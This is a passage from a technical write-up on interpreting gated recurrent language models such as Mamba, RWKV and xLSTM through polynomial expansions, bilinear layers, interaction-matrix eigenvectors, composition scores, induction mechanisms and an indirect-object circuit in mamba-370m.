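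$$y_L = c\sum_{j=1}^{L}\delta^{\,L-j}\;x_L\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{L}x_k\Big)x_j^2 .$$

Its degree is $L+2$, as their appendix states (the main text gives $L+3$). A linear attention layer has degree three, and $N$ stacked layers have degree at most $3^N$, so matching a single selective layer on 1,024 tokens would take at least seven linear attention layers. They also prove that four Mamba layers without the SiLU functions can represent any polynomial of bounded degree, given enough channels, learned position vectors and padding.

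A layer can have a high degree and still be simple. The polynomial above has only $L$ terms, and two numbers, $c$ and $\delta$, determine all their coefficients. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues interpret the degree as the number of tokens that interact, and illustrate it by counting the consecutive 1s that end at the current position. The recurrence $h_t = x_th_{t-1} + x_t$, which is the earlier example with $a=0$ and $b=1$, computes this count. After three tokens it gives $x_3 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3$. On sequences of 20 binary digits, one selective layer with two channels reached 84.8% accuracy, while four self-attention layers with four channels reached 55.8%.

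How close the polynomial layer is to a real Mamba depends on the simplification. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues trained 12-layer language models of about 30 million parameters on WikiText-103.

| Model | Transition | Step size in the write weight | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | exponential | yes | 25.73 |
| Simplified | polynomial | yes | 26.42 |
| Simplified | exponential | no | 29.49 |
| Simplified | polynomial | no | 31.12 |
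| Transformer | – | – | 28.31 |

A polynomial transition alone reduces performance only slightly, but the theory uses the version with both simplifications, which is 5.39 points worse than Mamba and also worse than the transformer. Each variant was trained from scratch, so the results show that a model can learn with polynomial gates, but not that a polynomial could replace the gates of an already trained Mamba.

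### One matrix per token

If a gate depends only on the current token, it needs no approximation at all. Any function of a token, including an exponential of a softplus, is linear in the token's one-hot vector, because the vector simply selects a value from a list. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, study networks that use this fact throughout. A linear second-order recurrent network has the update

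$$h_t = \Big(\sum_i x_t[i]\,A_i\Big)h_{t-1} ,$$

with no activation function. On one-hot inputs, they prove, such networks compute exactly the same functions as weighted automata with the same number of states. A weighted automaton has an initial vector, one matrix for each symbol and a readout. To process a string, it multiplies the initial vector by the symbols' matrices in order.

The Input Switched Affine Network of Foerster and colleagues can be written as an automaton. Appending a constant 1 to its state makes the affine update linear, so the network with 216 state entries becomes an automaton with 217 states. A first-layer Mamba-2 head without its short convolution is also an automaton, apart from normalisation and a readout that depends on the last token.

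The output is linear in each token's one-hot vector separately, so its degree equals the length of the text. For texts of ten tokens, the full table of coefficients would have about $10^{47}$ entries for each output, but one matrix per vocabulary token generates all of them. Rabusseau and colleagues call this property low tensor-train rank, a term from tensor algebra which means that the table factors into a chain of small matrices. The original recurrence is therefore the compact form of the polynomial.

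Automata theory also has a measure of a layer's memory that does not depend on the state's coordinates. It is the rank of the Hankel matrix, a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the value of the function the layer computes on the two joined together. The rank equals the smallest number of states with which any weighted automaton can compute that function. Rabusseau and colleagues estimated parts of the matrix from data to learn a network, and tested the method on small simulated examples. In principle, an analyst could use this rank to measure how much of a trained first layer's state is redundant.

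### When a few terms might be enough

From the second layer on, the gates can't be listed for each vocabulary token, and expanding them as polynomials requires series for the softplus and the exponential, which can fail badly. The Taylor series of the softplus around zero converges only for inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. For example, an input of about −4.6 produces a step size of 0.01, but the first three terms of the series give 1.04. An analyst would have to expand around typical inputs instead. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) avoids truncating the exponential by writing model outputs as polynomials in both the input and its exponential. This keeps the formula exact but adds variables that are not linear in the stream.

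Expanding the retention in powers of the step sizes is inaccurate where the gates matter most. In our earlier example, a Mamba-2 head with $a=-1$ has a step size of 0.1 for ordinary tokens and 3 for a full stop. The table gives the retention when we include only products of up to a given number of step sizes.

| Tokens after the source | 0 | up to 1 | up to 2 | up to 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
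| four ordinary tokens | 1 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.669 | 0.670 |
| three ordinary tokens and a full stop | 1 | −2.3 | 3.1 | −2.8 | 0.04 |

Expanding around a typical decay works better. Write each token's decay as $e^{-0.1}(1+\varepsilon_m)$, so that $\varepsilon_m$ is zero for ordinary tokens and −0.945 for a full stop. With one full stop after the source, a single correction gives the exact retention over four tokens, $e^{-0.4}(1-0.945) = 0.04$. With two full stops, a single correction for each gives −0.60, but the true value is 0.002, so we also need the term containing the product of the two corrections. The order of the expansion is now the number of unusual tokens that act together on the same content, so a low order is enough if such tokens are rare. In a text of 1,000 tokens, each state entry has about 500,000 terms with at most one correction, out of about $10^{301}$ terms in total.

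Some computations have no short polynomial expansion around any baseline. For a run of ten 1s, the counting recurrence returns 10, but its terms of degree one and two add up to only 2. In diagonal layers, the logarithm of a single path's weight is already an exact sum over tokens, so polynomials are most useful where that logarithm doesn't help, namely for outputs that sum over many sources and for transitions that don't commute.

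Nobody appears to have tried such a truncation on a trained Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM. Muca Cirone, Cohen-Karlik and their colleagues proved theorems about which functions a layer can represent for some choice of weights, and they chose weights that made the proofs work. The closest evidence comes from Bloch and colleagues, who trained models with products of several inputs built into a single layer. Using validation, they selected products of two or three inputs on all six time-series datasets, and on five of them this gave higher test accuracy than the first level alone. But they trained those models with a truncation already in place, and on signals rather than text.

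A low-order expansion would be useful for reading weights only if it reproduced a trained model's predictions on new text, with coefficients computed from the weights and one baseline for all texts. It would have to do clearly better than holding the gates at their baseline values, since otherwise the gate terms explain nothing. It should also predict the effect of replacing a token, including changes that pass only through gates, and its error should not grow with the length of the text. The terms would also need structure that a person can read. Eigenvectors provide this for a single product of two linear maps, but there is no equally standard way to decompose the coefficients from degree three upwards.

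## Comparison with bilinear layers

A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input entry by entry and has no other nonlinearity:

$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx) .$$

In a transformer, a bilinear layer replaces the MLP, and a third matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, maps the product of the layer's two linear factors back to the residual stream. The SwiGLU layers in models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 differ only in applying a SiLU to one of the factors. Mamba's output gate also multiplies a SiLU of one signal by another signal. Bilinear layers therefore show how much an analyst could learn from a gate's weights if the gate had no activation function.

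### One tensor for the whole layer

Writing out entry $a$ of the output gives

$$g(x)_a = \Big(\sum_i w_{ai}x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{aj}x_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} b_{aij}\,x_ix_j, \qquad b_{aij} = w_{ai}v_{aj} .$$

The numbers $b_{aij}$ form a third-order tensor with one index for the output and two for the input. This tensor is the same for every input, so finding it doesn't require running the model.

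Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, explains why bilinear layers are easier to analyse than ordinary MLPs. A bilinear layer multiplies one linear function of the input by another, $Vx$. If the input is a sum of features, the output is therefore a sum over pairs of features, and an analyst can study each pair separately. An MLP with a ReLU also multiplies a linear function by a second factor, which is 1 for active neurons and 0 for the others. But that factor depends on all the features together, and in general one has to run the layer to find it.

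### The MLP joins the path expansion

Sharkey then adds a bilinear MLP to the one-layer attention-only transformer of Elhage and colleagues. Let $e_i$ be the embedded token at position $i$, and let $m_i^h = \sum_j A^h_{ij}W^h_{OV}e_j$ be what head $h$ moves there. The MLP reads $e_i + \sum_h m_i^h$ through both of its matrices, and multiplying out gives

$$(We_i)\odot(Ve_i) + \sum_h (Wm_i^h)\odot(Ve_i) + \sum_h (We_i)\odot(Vm_i^h) + \sum_{h,h'}(Wm_i^h)\odot(Vm_i^{h'}) .$$

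Multiplying each term by $W_UW_{\text{down}}$ gives its contribution to the logits, which is added to the direct path and head terms of the attention-only model. The first term depends only on the current token. The next two multiply the current token by a signal that a head has moved, and the last multiplies two moved signals. With 12 heads, each factor has 13 sources, so there are 169 products.

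(Sharkey writes the coefficient of the last term as $A^hA^{h'}$, which in a two-layer attention-only model denotes a virtual head. Here neither head reads the other's output. Both deliver to position $i$, and the coefficient for source tokens $j$ and $k$ is $A^h_{ij}A^{h'}_{ik}$.)

In attention-only models, a head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay". The terms that involve the present token remove this limitation, because a product of "keep" and "in" can raise the probability of "mind" without raising that of "bay".

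The attention patterns still come from a softmax, so the expression is linear in these products only when the patterns are held fixed. Sharkey trained no models for the note and left the expansion of deeper transformers to the reader. The tables are also too large to read, since a table over the current token, one attended token and the output token has about $10^{14}$ entries for a vocabulary of 50,000.

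### Eigenvectors of an interaction matrix

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) summarises the tensor with an interaction matrix $Q$ for a chosen output direction $u$, such as the unembedding vector of one class. $Q$ is the sum of the tensor's slices weighted by the entries of $u$, and the layer's output along $u$ is $x^\top Qx$.

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing, because swapping the two copies of $x$ reverses its sign but leaves the value unchanged. One can therefore replace $Q$ with its symmetric part, which has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and orthogonal eigenvectors $f_i$:

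$$x^\top Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(f_i^\top x)^2 .$$

The eigenvectors no longer interact with one another, and an analyst can start with the largest eigenvalues. For example, the output $x_1x_2$ has the symmetric matrix with $\tfrac12$ in both off-diagonal places. Its eigenvalues are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the decomposition is

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

If only one input is present, the two squares cancel. A pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign therefore suggests an AND gate.

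### Digits and negations

Pearce and colleagues first trained image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were non-negligible. The two largest positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 detected its top stroke at different heights, and the next two detected the bottom curve. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. An earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), reports that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

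They also tried a public interpretability challenge, in which a network labels digits by a hidden rule. The rule was to answer "true" for images similar to one particular "1" or to its negative. A bilinear network trained on the task had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target image. However, the method could not analyse the challenge's original network, because that network was not bilinear.

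The language experiment used a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Deeper layers have no obvious output directions, so the directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express recorded activations as sums of a few features. One output feature in layer 4 activates on negations such as "not" and raises the logits of positive words such as "good". In its interaction matrix, features that promote negative words interact strongly with negation features, but features of the same kind interact only weakly. The matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative eigenvalue (−0.66), as expected of an AND gate.

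An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, and of 0.76 across only the cases where the feature was active. The interactions come from the weights, but the features come from data, so the circuit is not purely weight-based. Pearce and colleagues also say they cherry-picked this circuit.

A broader test used three language models with up to 335 million parameters. For most output features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75. However, the correlation depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the mean correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. A low correlation may therefore reflect poor features rather than complicated weights.

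Replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer costs little at this scale. The table gives the loss of six-layer models with about 30 million parameters.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU (ReLU on one factor) | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but each of its training steps took longer.

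### Deeper stacks and attention

In a stack of bilinear layers, one can treat each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before it, and so on down to the input. *Weight-based Decomposition* did this for two layers, but the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. Two layers of width 300 already produce as many as 90,000 eigenvectors for each digit.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them. It treats the stack as one large tensor built from small ones and computes, for each layer, which directions matter to the whole network's output. In a three-layer model that classified photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy, removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy. Looking at each layer separately would have missed this. By one measure of effective dimension,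 the input to the second layer had 3.3 dimensions in the whole-network analysis and 165.9 when the layer was decomposed alone.

The model was also simpler than its architecture allows. Three bilinear layers can represent polynomials of degree eight, but about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices lay in products with a constant input, which are linear. The paper describes the model's accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks, although the ReLU baseline scored 1.5 to 2.2 points higher at every depth.

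Attention can also do without its softmax. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use bilinear attention, which multiplies two unnormalised scores:

$$A_{ts} = \big(x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_s\big)\big(x_t^\top W'_{QK}\,x_s\big) .$$

With the value included, the output has degree five in the input. A transformer made of such layers is a polynomial throughout, so one can compute from the weights how similar two models are as functions. The measure equals 1 only if one model's output is a positive multiple of the other's, regardless of how their weights are arranged.

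They tested the new measure on an image classifier trained to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared. They scored each measure by how sharply it separated versions of the model from before and after this training. Comparing outputs on clean images gave 0.09 and comparing raw weights gave 0.15, while the new measure gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for "9". They also applied it to 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention. They propose comparing individual paths next, following Elhage and colleagues.

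A model with exact algebra can still be hard to interpret. Logan Riggs, one of that paper's senior authors, writes in *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models* (2026) that he cannot yet interpret a fully polynomial transformer the size of GPT-2 small.

### The products inside a gated recurrence

A gated recurrent layer contains several products of the same kind. Each would be bilinear without activation functions, but most multiply signals from different tokens.

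| Product | Source of the factors | Suitable decomposition | Activation functions in trained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write vector and content | one token | eigenvectors | SiLU on both in Mamba-2; none in the mLSTM |
| Read vector and write vector (the match) | present token and an earlier one | singular vectors | SiLU on both in Mamba-2; none in the mLSTM |
| Output gate and remembered content | present token and an earlier one | singular vectors | SiLU on the gate in Mamba; sigmoid in the mLSTM |
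| Successive decays | every token in between | none of these | exponential or sigmoid |

The output gate looks most like a bilinear layer. Take a Mamba-2 head, remove the SiLU from its gate and its content, and leave out the convolution and the normalisation. For an output direction $u$, the head then contributes

$$\sum_{s\le t} P_{ts}\; x_t^\top Q_u\, x_s, \qquad Q_u = W_z^\top\,\text{diag}(W_{\text{out}}^\top u)\,W_x ,$$

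where $P_{ts}$ is the weight with which token $t$ reads token $s$, and all three matrices cover only the head's channels. The matrix $Q_u$ depends only on the weights and has rank at most 64 or 128, the number of channels.

Unlike in a bilinear MLP, the vectors on the two sides of $Q_u$ differ: the left one comes from the present token and the right one from a remembered token. The antisymmetric part therefore doesn't cancel, except at $s=t$. Suppose the gate responds to "in" and the content to "keep", so that $Q_u$ has a single entry of 1, in the row for "in" and the column for "keep". Symmetrising $Q_u$ would give the wrong answer whichever token came first.

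| Remembered token | Present token | $x_t^\top Q_ux_s$ | With $Q_u$ made symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | in | 1 | 0.5 |
| in | keep | 0 | 0.5 |

The singular value decomposition preserves the order of the two tokens. It writes $Q_u$ as a sum of terms, each with a direction for the present token, a direction for the remembered token and a strength. An analyst can read each term as "this now, together with that earlier, changes the output along $u$ by this much". Mamba-1 needs no decomposition, because each channel is its own head and already has a single direction for each token.

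This product also lets the effect of "keep" on the output of a recurrent layer depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at", as Sharkey's mixed terms do in a transformer. One gated layer without an MLP can therefore make "keep … in mind" more likely without doing the same for "keep … in bay".

The inner product of $C_t$ and $B_s$ is likewise bilinear, but across two positions. The mLSTM's query-key product already has this form, apart from biases and any convolution. Each pair of singular vectors of $W_q^\top W_k$ then matches a direction in the current token's representation with a direction in an earlier token's.

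Eigenvectors suit only the write, because both of its factors come from the same token. Along a state direction given by a matrix $U$, the mLSTM writes $x_s^\top W_k^\top UW_v\,x_s$ times its input gate. The symmetric part of $W_k^\top UW_v$ shows which inputs write most strongly in that direction. Analysts would still need to choose $U$, as Pearce and colleagues needed output directions for their deeper layers.

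A single bilinear layer has no counterpart to the decay. Its output is always of degree two, whereas a path through a recurrent model contains one decay factor for each token it crosses, or 100 factors across 100 tokens.

### A recurrence without activation functions

These comparisons suggest a recurrent layer designed for analysis, as the Input Switched Affine Network was, but built from bilinear gates:

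$$\text{output}_t = W_{\text{out}}\Big((W_zx_t)\odot\sum_{s\le t}\lambda^{t-s}\,\big(x_t^\top W_q^\top W_k\,x_s\big)\,W_v\,x_s\Big) .$$

(The term "bilinear RNN" already has another use. It appears in the title of *Comba* (2025), and in control theory a bilinear system is one that multiplies its state by its input.)

With a constant decay $\lambda$, the output has degree four for texts of any length. In a one-layer model without normalisation, the effect of an earlier token on a logit is the product of $\lambda^{t-s}$, an entry from a match table and an entry from the table that $Q_u$ generates. All three come from the weights, so no gates need to be held fixed. However, the head's state decays only with distance, so the head can't clear it at a full stop.

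An input-dependent decay without an activation function, $\alpha_t = a + w^\top x_t$, would restore selective forgetting, but nothing would keep it below 1. If it averaged 1.05 over 200 tokens, the state would grow about 17,000-fold. The polynomial degree would also rise with the length of the text. A compromise is to keep the exponential or sigmoid for the decay and remove every other activation function. An analyst would then need to record only the normalisation divisors and one decay per head and token. In the first layer, the decays wouldn't need recording either, because they could be looked up in a table over the vocabulary.

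Some evidence suggests that removing the other activation functions does little harm to performance. Mamba-3 has no SiLU on its content, and Pitorro and Treviso removed it from a trained Mamba-2 with almost no loss in translation quality. H3 goes further and combines fixed recurrences with plain multiplications, but it is worse than attention at recalling earlier pairs.

Bilinear attention provides a larger test, because it is also a recurrence. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, uses the identity

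$$(q\cdot k)(q'\cdot k') = (q\otimes q')\cdot(k\otimes k') ,$$

where $q\otimes q'$ lists every product of an entry of $q$ with an entry of $q'$. The layer can therefore add $(k\otimes k')\,v^\top$ to a state at each token and read it with $q\otimes q'$. In the common template, this is a layer whose transition is the identity. The state is large, though. A head with 128 dimensions needs about 2.1 million numbers, compared with 16,384 for ordinary linear attention.

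Riggs trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each, combining bilinear or SwiGLU MLPs with bilinear or softmax attention, and compared how much data they needed to reach the same loss. Bilinear and SwiGLU MLPs did about equally well. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches than the standard model with SwiGLU and softmax attention, although bilinear attention also gave it about 10% more parameters. Smaller bilinear models did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings tuned for softmax attention. Allowing for such problems, he estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

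The result supports reading and writing without activation functions, but these models had no decay. They also normalised their queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation.

### Trained models with SiLU gates

None of this applies directly to the weights of a trained Mamba, because removing a SiLU amounts to fixing its sigmoid at one half for every input. The bilinear version gives 1.5 instead of 2.86 at $z=3$, and −1.5 instead of −0.14 at $z=-3$. Using the true sigmoid values recorded on a text makes the interaction matrix exact, but only for that text. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, draws the same distinction for transformers, contrasting bilinear MLPs, which have one tensor for all inputs, with TensorLens, which writes an entire standard transformer as a single operator that depends on the input.

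The blogger guydar proves in *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."* that if an input direction has a strong effect in a bilinear MLP, that direction or its reverse has at least half that effect in the SwiGLU MLP with the same weights. For a very large input, each sigmoid is nearly 0 or 1, and reversing the input swaps the two. The outputs for the input and its reverse therefore add up to the bilinear output, so at least one of them is at least half as large. But the proof needs the input to grow without limit, and real models normalise it. The SwiGLU layer may also have strong directions that the bilinear layer lacks.

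The other option is to change the model. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a transformer with 1.1 billion parameters, while gradually turning its SiLU into a linear function over 120 million tokens. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained the same way with its SiLU intact. The same schedule could remove the SiLU from Mamba's output gate, but the effect on Mamba's loss would need to be measured. The resulting interaction matrices would describe the converted model, and the original might compute the same outputs differently.

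## Composition between layers and the case of induction

Later layers read what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Attention heads can do this in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues named V-, Q- and K-composition, while a gated recurrent layer can do it in five.

### Five inputs to the next layer

In a two-layer Mamba-2 without convolutions, normalisation or SiLUs, the second layer reads $x_t = e_t + m_t$ at token $t$, where $e_t$ is the embedded token and $m_t$ is the first layer's output. The second layer computes five quantities from $x_t$, each with its own weights, and $m_t$ can act through any of them.

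| What the first layer changes in the second | Weights it passes through | Counterpart in attention |
|---|---|---|
| content | $W_x$ | V-composition |
| read vector $C_t$ | $W_C$ | Q-composition |
| write vector $B_t$ | $W_B$ | K-composition |
| step size, and so the decay | $w_\Delta$ | none |
| output gate | $W_z$ | none |

Through the content, $m_t$ becomes part of what the second layer carries. Through the read and write vectors, it changes the match:

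$$C_tB_s = (e_t+m_t)^\top W_C^\top W_B\,(e_s+m_s).$$

This multiplies out into four terms, just as a second-layer attention score does.

The step size at a token affects the weight of every earlier token in the output at every later token. In attention, changing the residual stream at a token changes only the scores in which that token is the query or the key. The weights of other query-key pairs change only through the softmax's denominator, and only for queries that can attend to the token.

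For example, suppose an ordinary token has a step size of 0.1, which comes from a softplus input of $-2.25$. If the first layer adds 5.2 to that input, the step size rises to 3.0, and a second-layer head with $a=-1$ keeps only 5% of its state. A first-layer head that detects the end of a quotation could clear the second layer's memory this way. The effects of different heads on the step size are not additive. If two heads each contribute 2.6, either one alone would raise the step size to 0.88, but together they raise it to 3.0.

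The output gate determines how much of each channel's remembered content returns to the residual stream. Earlier layers can change both where a recurrent layer reads and how it transforms what it reads, whereas in an attention head they can change only where it reads, because the OV matrix is fixed.

The other architectures vary this list slightly. The mLSTM has separate input and forget gates, so the fourth route splits into two. In delta-rule layers, keys also determine what is erased, so an earlier layer can remove other tokens' values by changing a key.

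### Composition scores

The Frobenius-norm ratio that Elhage and colleagues used for attention heads also works here. Let $M_1$ be the matrix by which a first-layer head turns what it reads into what it writes, and let $R$ be the matrix through which the second layer reads it. The score is

$$\frac{\lVert R\,M_1\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert M_1\rVert_F}.$$

$R$ is $W_{\text{out}}W_x$, restricted to one second-layer head, for the content. It is $W_C^\top W_B$ for the write vector and $W_B^\top W_C$ for the read vector. It is the single row $w_\Delta^\top$ for the step size and $W_z$ for the output gate. If the two matrices have random orientations in a stream of $d$ dimensions, the expected squared score is exactly $1/d$ in all five cases. The baseline to subtract is the square root of this, about 0.03 for a stream of 1,024 dimensions.

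By default, all heads of a Mamba-2 layer share $W_B$ and $W_C$, so a first-layer head has the same read and write scores with every head of a given later layer. Only the other three scores can differ between those heads.

An analyst would also want the sign of the effect on the step size, which a norm discards. The vector $w_\Delta^\top M_1W_E$ keeps the sign. Its entry for each vocabulary token is the amount by which the second layer's softplus input rises or falls when the first-layer head moves that token.

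Per-channel gates complicate all of these scores, because $M_1$ contains them:

$$M_1 = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}(g_t)\,\text{diag}(\sigma_s)\,W_x .$$

Suppose two channels of a head respond to the same feature, and one writes $+1$ and the other $-1$ along a direction that the next layer reads. With both gates at 1, the contributions cancel and the score is zero, but with gates of 1 and 0.1, the next layer receives 0.9. Using $W_{\text{out}}$ alone in place of $M_1$ avoids these false zeros, but it counts channels whose gates are nearly always closed.

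Each Mamba-1 channel is a head of rank one, so its gate multiplies the score's numerator and denominator equally and cancels. The content score is then the absolute cosine similarity between one channel's output vector and another's input vector. Only the content and output-gate scores can be computed from the weights alone, because Mamba-1 computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the step size from the content after its SiLU. The $R$ for these three therefore contains sigmoids, whose values an analyst has to record on a text or average over many texts.

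Nobody appears to have published such scores for a trained Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM.

### Induction in one layer

In a transformer, induction (predicting B after A because "A B" appeared earlier) takes two attention heads in different layers, as *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) notes.

A short convolution can replace the previous-token head. In Mamba-2, the convolution has separate filters for the write vector, the read vector and the content. Gu and Dao illustrate induction with the name "Harry Potter". A single layer could complete the name as follows.

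1. At "Potter", the write vector's filters put their weight on the previous token, so $B$ represents "Harry".
2. The content's filters put their weight on the present token, so the layer stores "Potter" under "Harry".
3. The decays at the following tokens stay close to 1, so the association survives.
4. At the next "Harry", the read vector's filters put their weight on the present token, so $C$ also represents "Harry" and matches what the layer stored.
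5. The output projection turns the retrieved content into a higher logit for "Potter".

To see this in the algebra, let $b_l$ and $c_k$ be the filter weights of the write and read vectors at offsets $l$ and $k$. Without the SiLUs, a filter of length four gives the match

$$C_tB_s=\sum_{k=0}^{3}\sum_{l=0}^{3}\, x_{t-k}^\top\, W_C^\top\,\text{diag}(c_k\odot b_l)\,W_B\; x_{s-l}.$$

Each of the 16 terms compares a token near the reader with a token near the source. Induction uses the term with $k=0$ and $l=1$, which compares the current token with the token before the source. The corresponding term in an induction head is $e_t^\top W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}e_{s-1}$. Here the diagonal matrix of filter weights replaces the previous-token head, and there is no attention pattern to freeze. In a one-layer model, an analyst could multiply this term out over the vocabulary and check whether identical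 tokens match, as Elhage and colleagues did for induction heads.

RWKV's token shift does the same job with two tokens instead of four. If the key takes its input from $x_{t-1}$ while the value and the receptance take theirs from $x_t$, each value is stored under the previous token. The convolution in the original xLSTM block also suits induction, because it isn't applied to the values. In Mamba-1, $W_B$, $W_C$ and the values all use the same convolved vector, so some channels would have to hold the previous token and others the present one. $W_B$ could then read the previous token's channels and $W_C$ the present token's.

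### Associative recall

Gu and Dao tested induction on two-layer models because attention needs two layers for it, so Mamba's perfect score doesn't show that its layers work together. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer models on associative recall and examined their internals. In this task, a text lists 32 key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model must give its value. The vocabulary had 8,192 keys and values, and the training set had about 100,000 texts.

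To locate the mechanism, they replaced the key in the list with another token, which removes the information needed for the answer. They then restored the original residual stream entering the second layer, one position at a time. If restoring it at the value's position recovers the correct answer, the first layer has moved the key's identity to that position, as in transformer induction. If restoring it at the final query recovers the correct answer, the first layer has retrieved the value by itself. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in percent, for models with 256 dimensions. Based is a hybrid of short convolutions and linear attention.

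| Model | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Attention and Based use both layers to solve the task, while Mamba and DeltaNet solve it in the first. Tests with one-layer models confirm this. Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy with one layer, compared with 91.25% with two, whereas one-layer attention failed to learn the task.

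The convolution was essential. Mamba's filters normally cover four tokens. Accuracy stayed near zero without the convolution or with a filter of length one, and jumped at length two, the shortest that includes the previous token.

Arora and colleagues then restored activations at the output of the convolution. In one of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the convolution moved the key's identity to the value, as in the "Harry Potter" example. In the other nine, it moved the key's identity one token further, to the next key in the list. A filter of length four reaches both the key and its value from there, so the layer can store the pair one token late. Arora and colleagues count this as induction because the layer first associates the key with its value and then retrieves the value. In the formula above, this means that the write vector uses offset two instead of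 one, and the content uses offset one.

They also designed a task in which the convolution helps less. In associative treecall, a random grammar generates the text, and the model must give the parent of a symbol in the grammar's tree. The distance between symbol and parent varies, so no fixed offset can link them. Mamba matched or outperformed every other architecture on this task. Without its convolution it still reached 93.4% at 256 dimensions, and restoring the stream at the value now repaired most of the damage, so Mamba without a convolution had learned induction across two layers. This is the clearest evidence so far of composition between the layers of a gated recurrent model, although the model was tiny and the vocabulary had only 20 symbols.

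Evidence from larger models is weaker. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges. But induction was measured by the cosine similarity between recurrent states at matching positions, which doesn't show that those states cause the prediction.

### Indirect objects in a trained Mamba

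*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies mamba-370m, a pretrained language model with 48 layers, numbered from 0. A typical prompt begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office" and breaks off in the next sentence, after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is "Lucas", and the model gets about 96% of such prompts right.

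They changed one name in the prompt, recorded the resulting activations and inserted them into a run on the original prompt. The answer changed most when they did this at the input to layer 0 or layer 39. To find out which layers move information between tokens, they gave every layer's convolution the altered input and then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set found this way, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them, so it mostly processes each token in place.

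In layer 39, the recurrent state stores each name one token late. The layer's own convolution causes this shift, not an earlier layer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the convolution's inputs separately for each offset and found that, at the position just after a name, the offset that mattered was the previous token. (In this model the filter's furthest offset is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code, so the filter reaches back two tokens instead of three.) Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave open why the model shifts names. The shift resembles the late storage that Arora and colleagues found, but it isn't evidence of induction by itself, because nobody has shown which key the layer stores a name under.

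They also overwrote names. At the position after a name, they subtracted that name's average input to the recurrence and added another name's. This changed the output to the desired name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those from the fourth and fifth, where a name appears for the second time, were much less compatible with the first three.

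Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that a layer before 39 must already have marked repeated names, because layer 39's filter is too short to reach the first mention, and both the third and the fifth name follow "and". The filter also covers the word after the name, such as "went" or "gave", which could in principle separate the two cases. But the first three names are also followed by different tokens and are still interchangeable, so the conclusion seems right. Layer 39 thus depends on an earlier layer moving information between tokens, and layer 15 is an obvious candidate.

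An automatic search for important connections between layers also pointed to layer 39. A finer search treated the convolution's offsets, the recurrence and the output-gate branch within each layer as separate parts, and the circuit it found kept 88% accuracy on new prompts. The only finding drawn from this finer search is again the name shift.

### What the convolution makes harder

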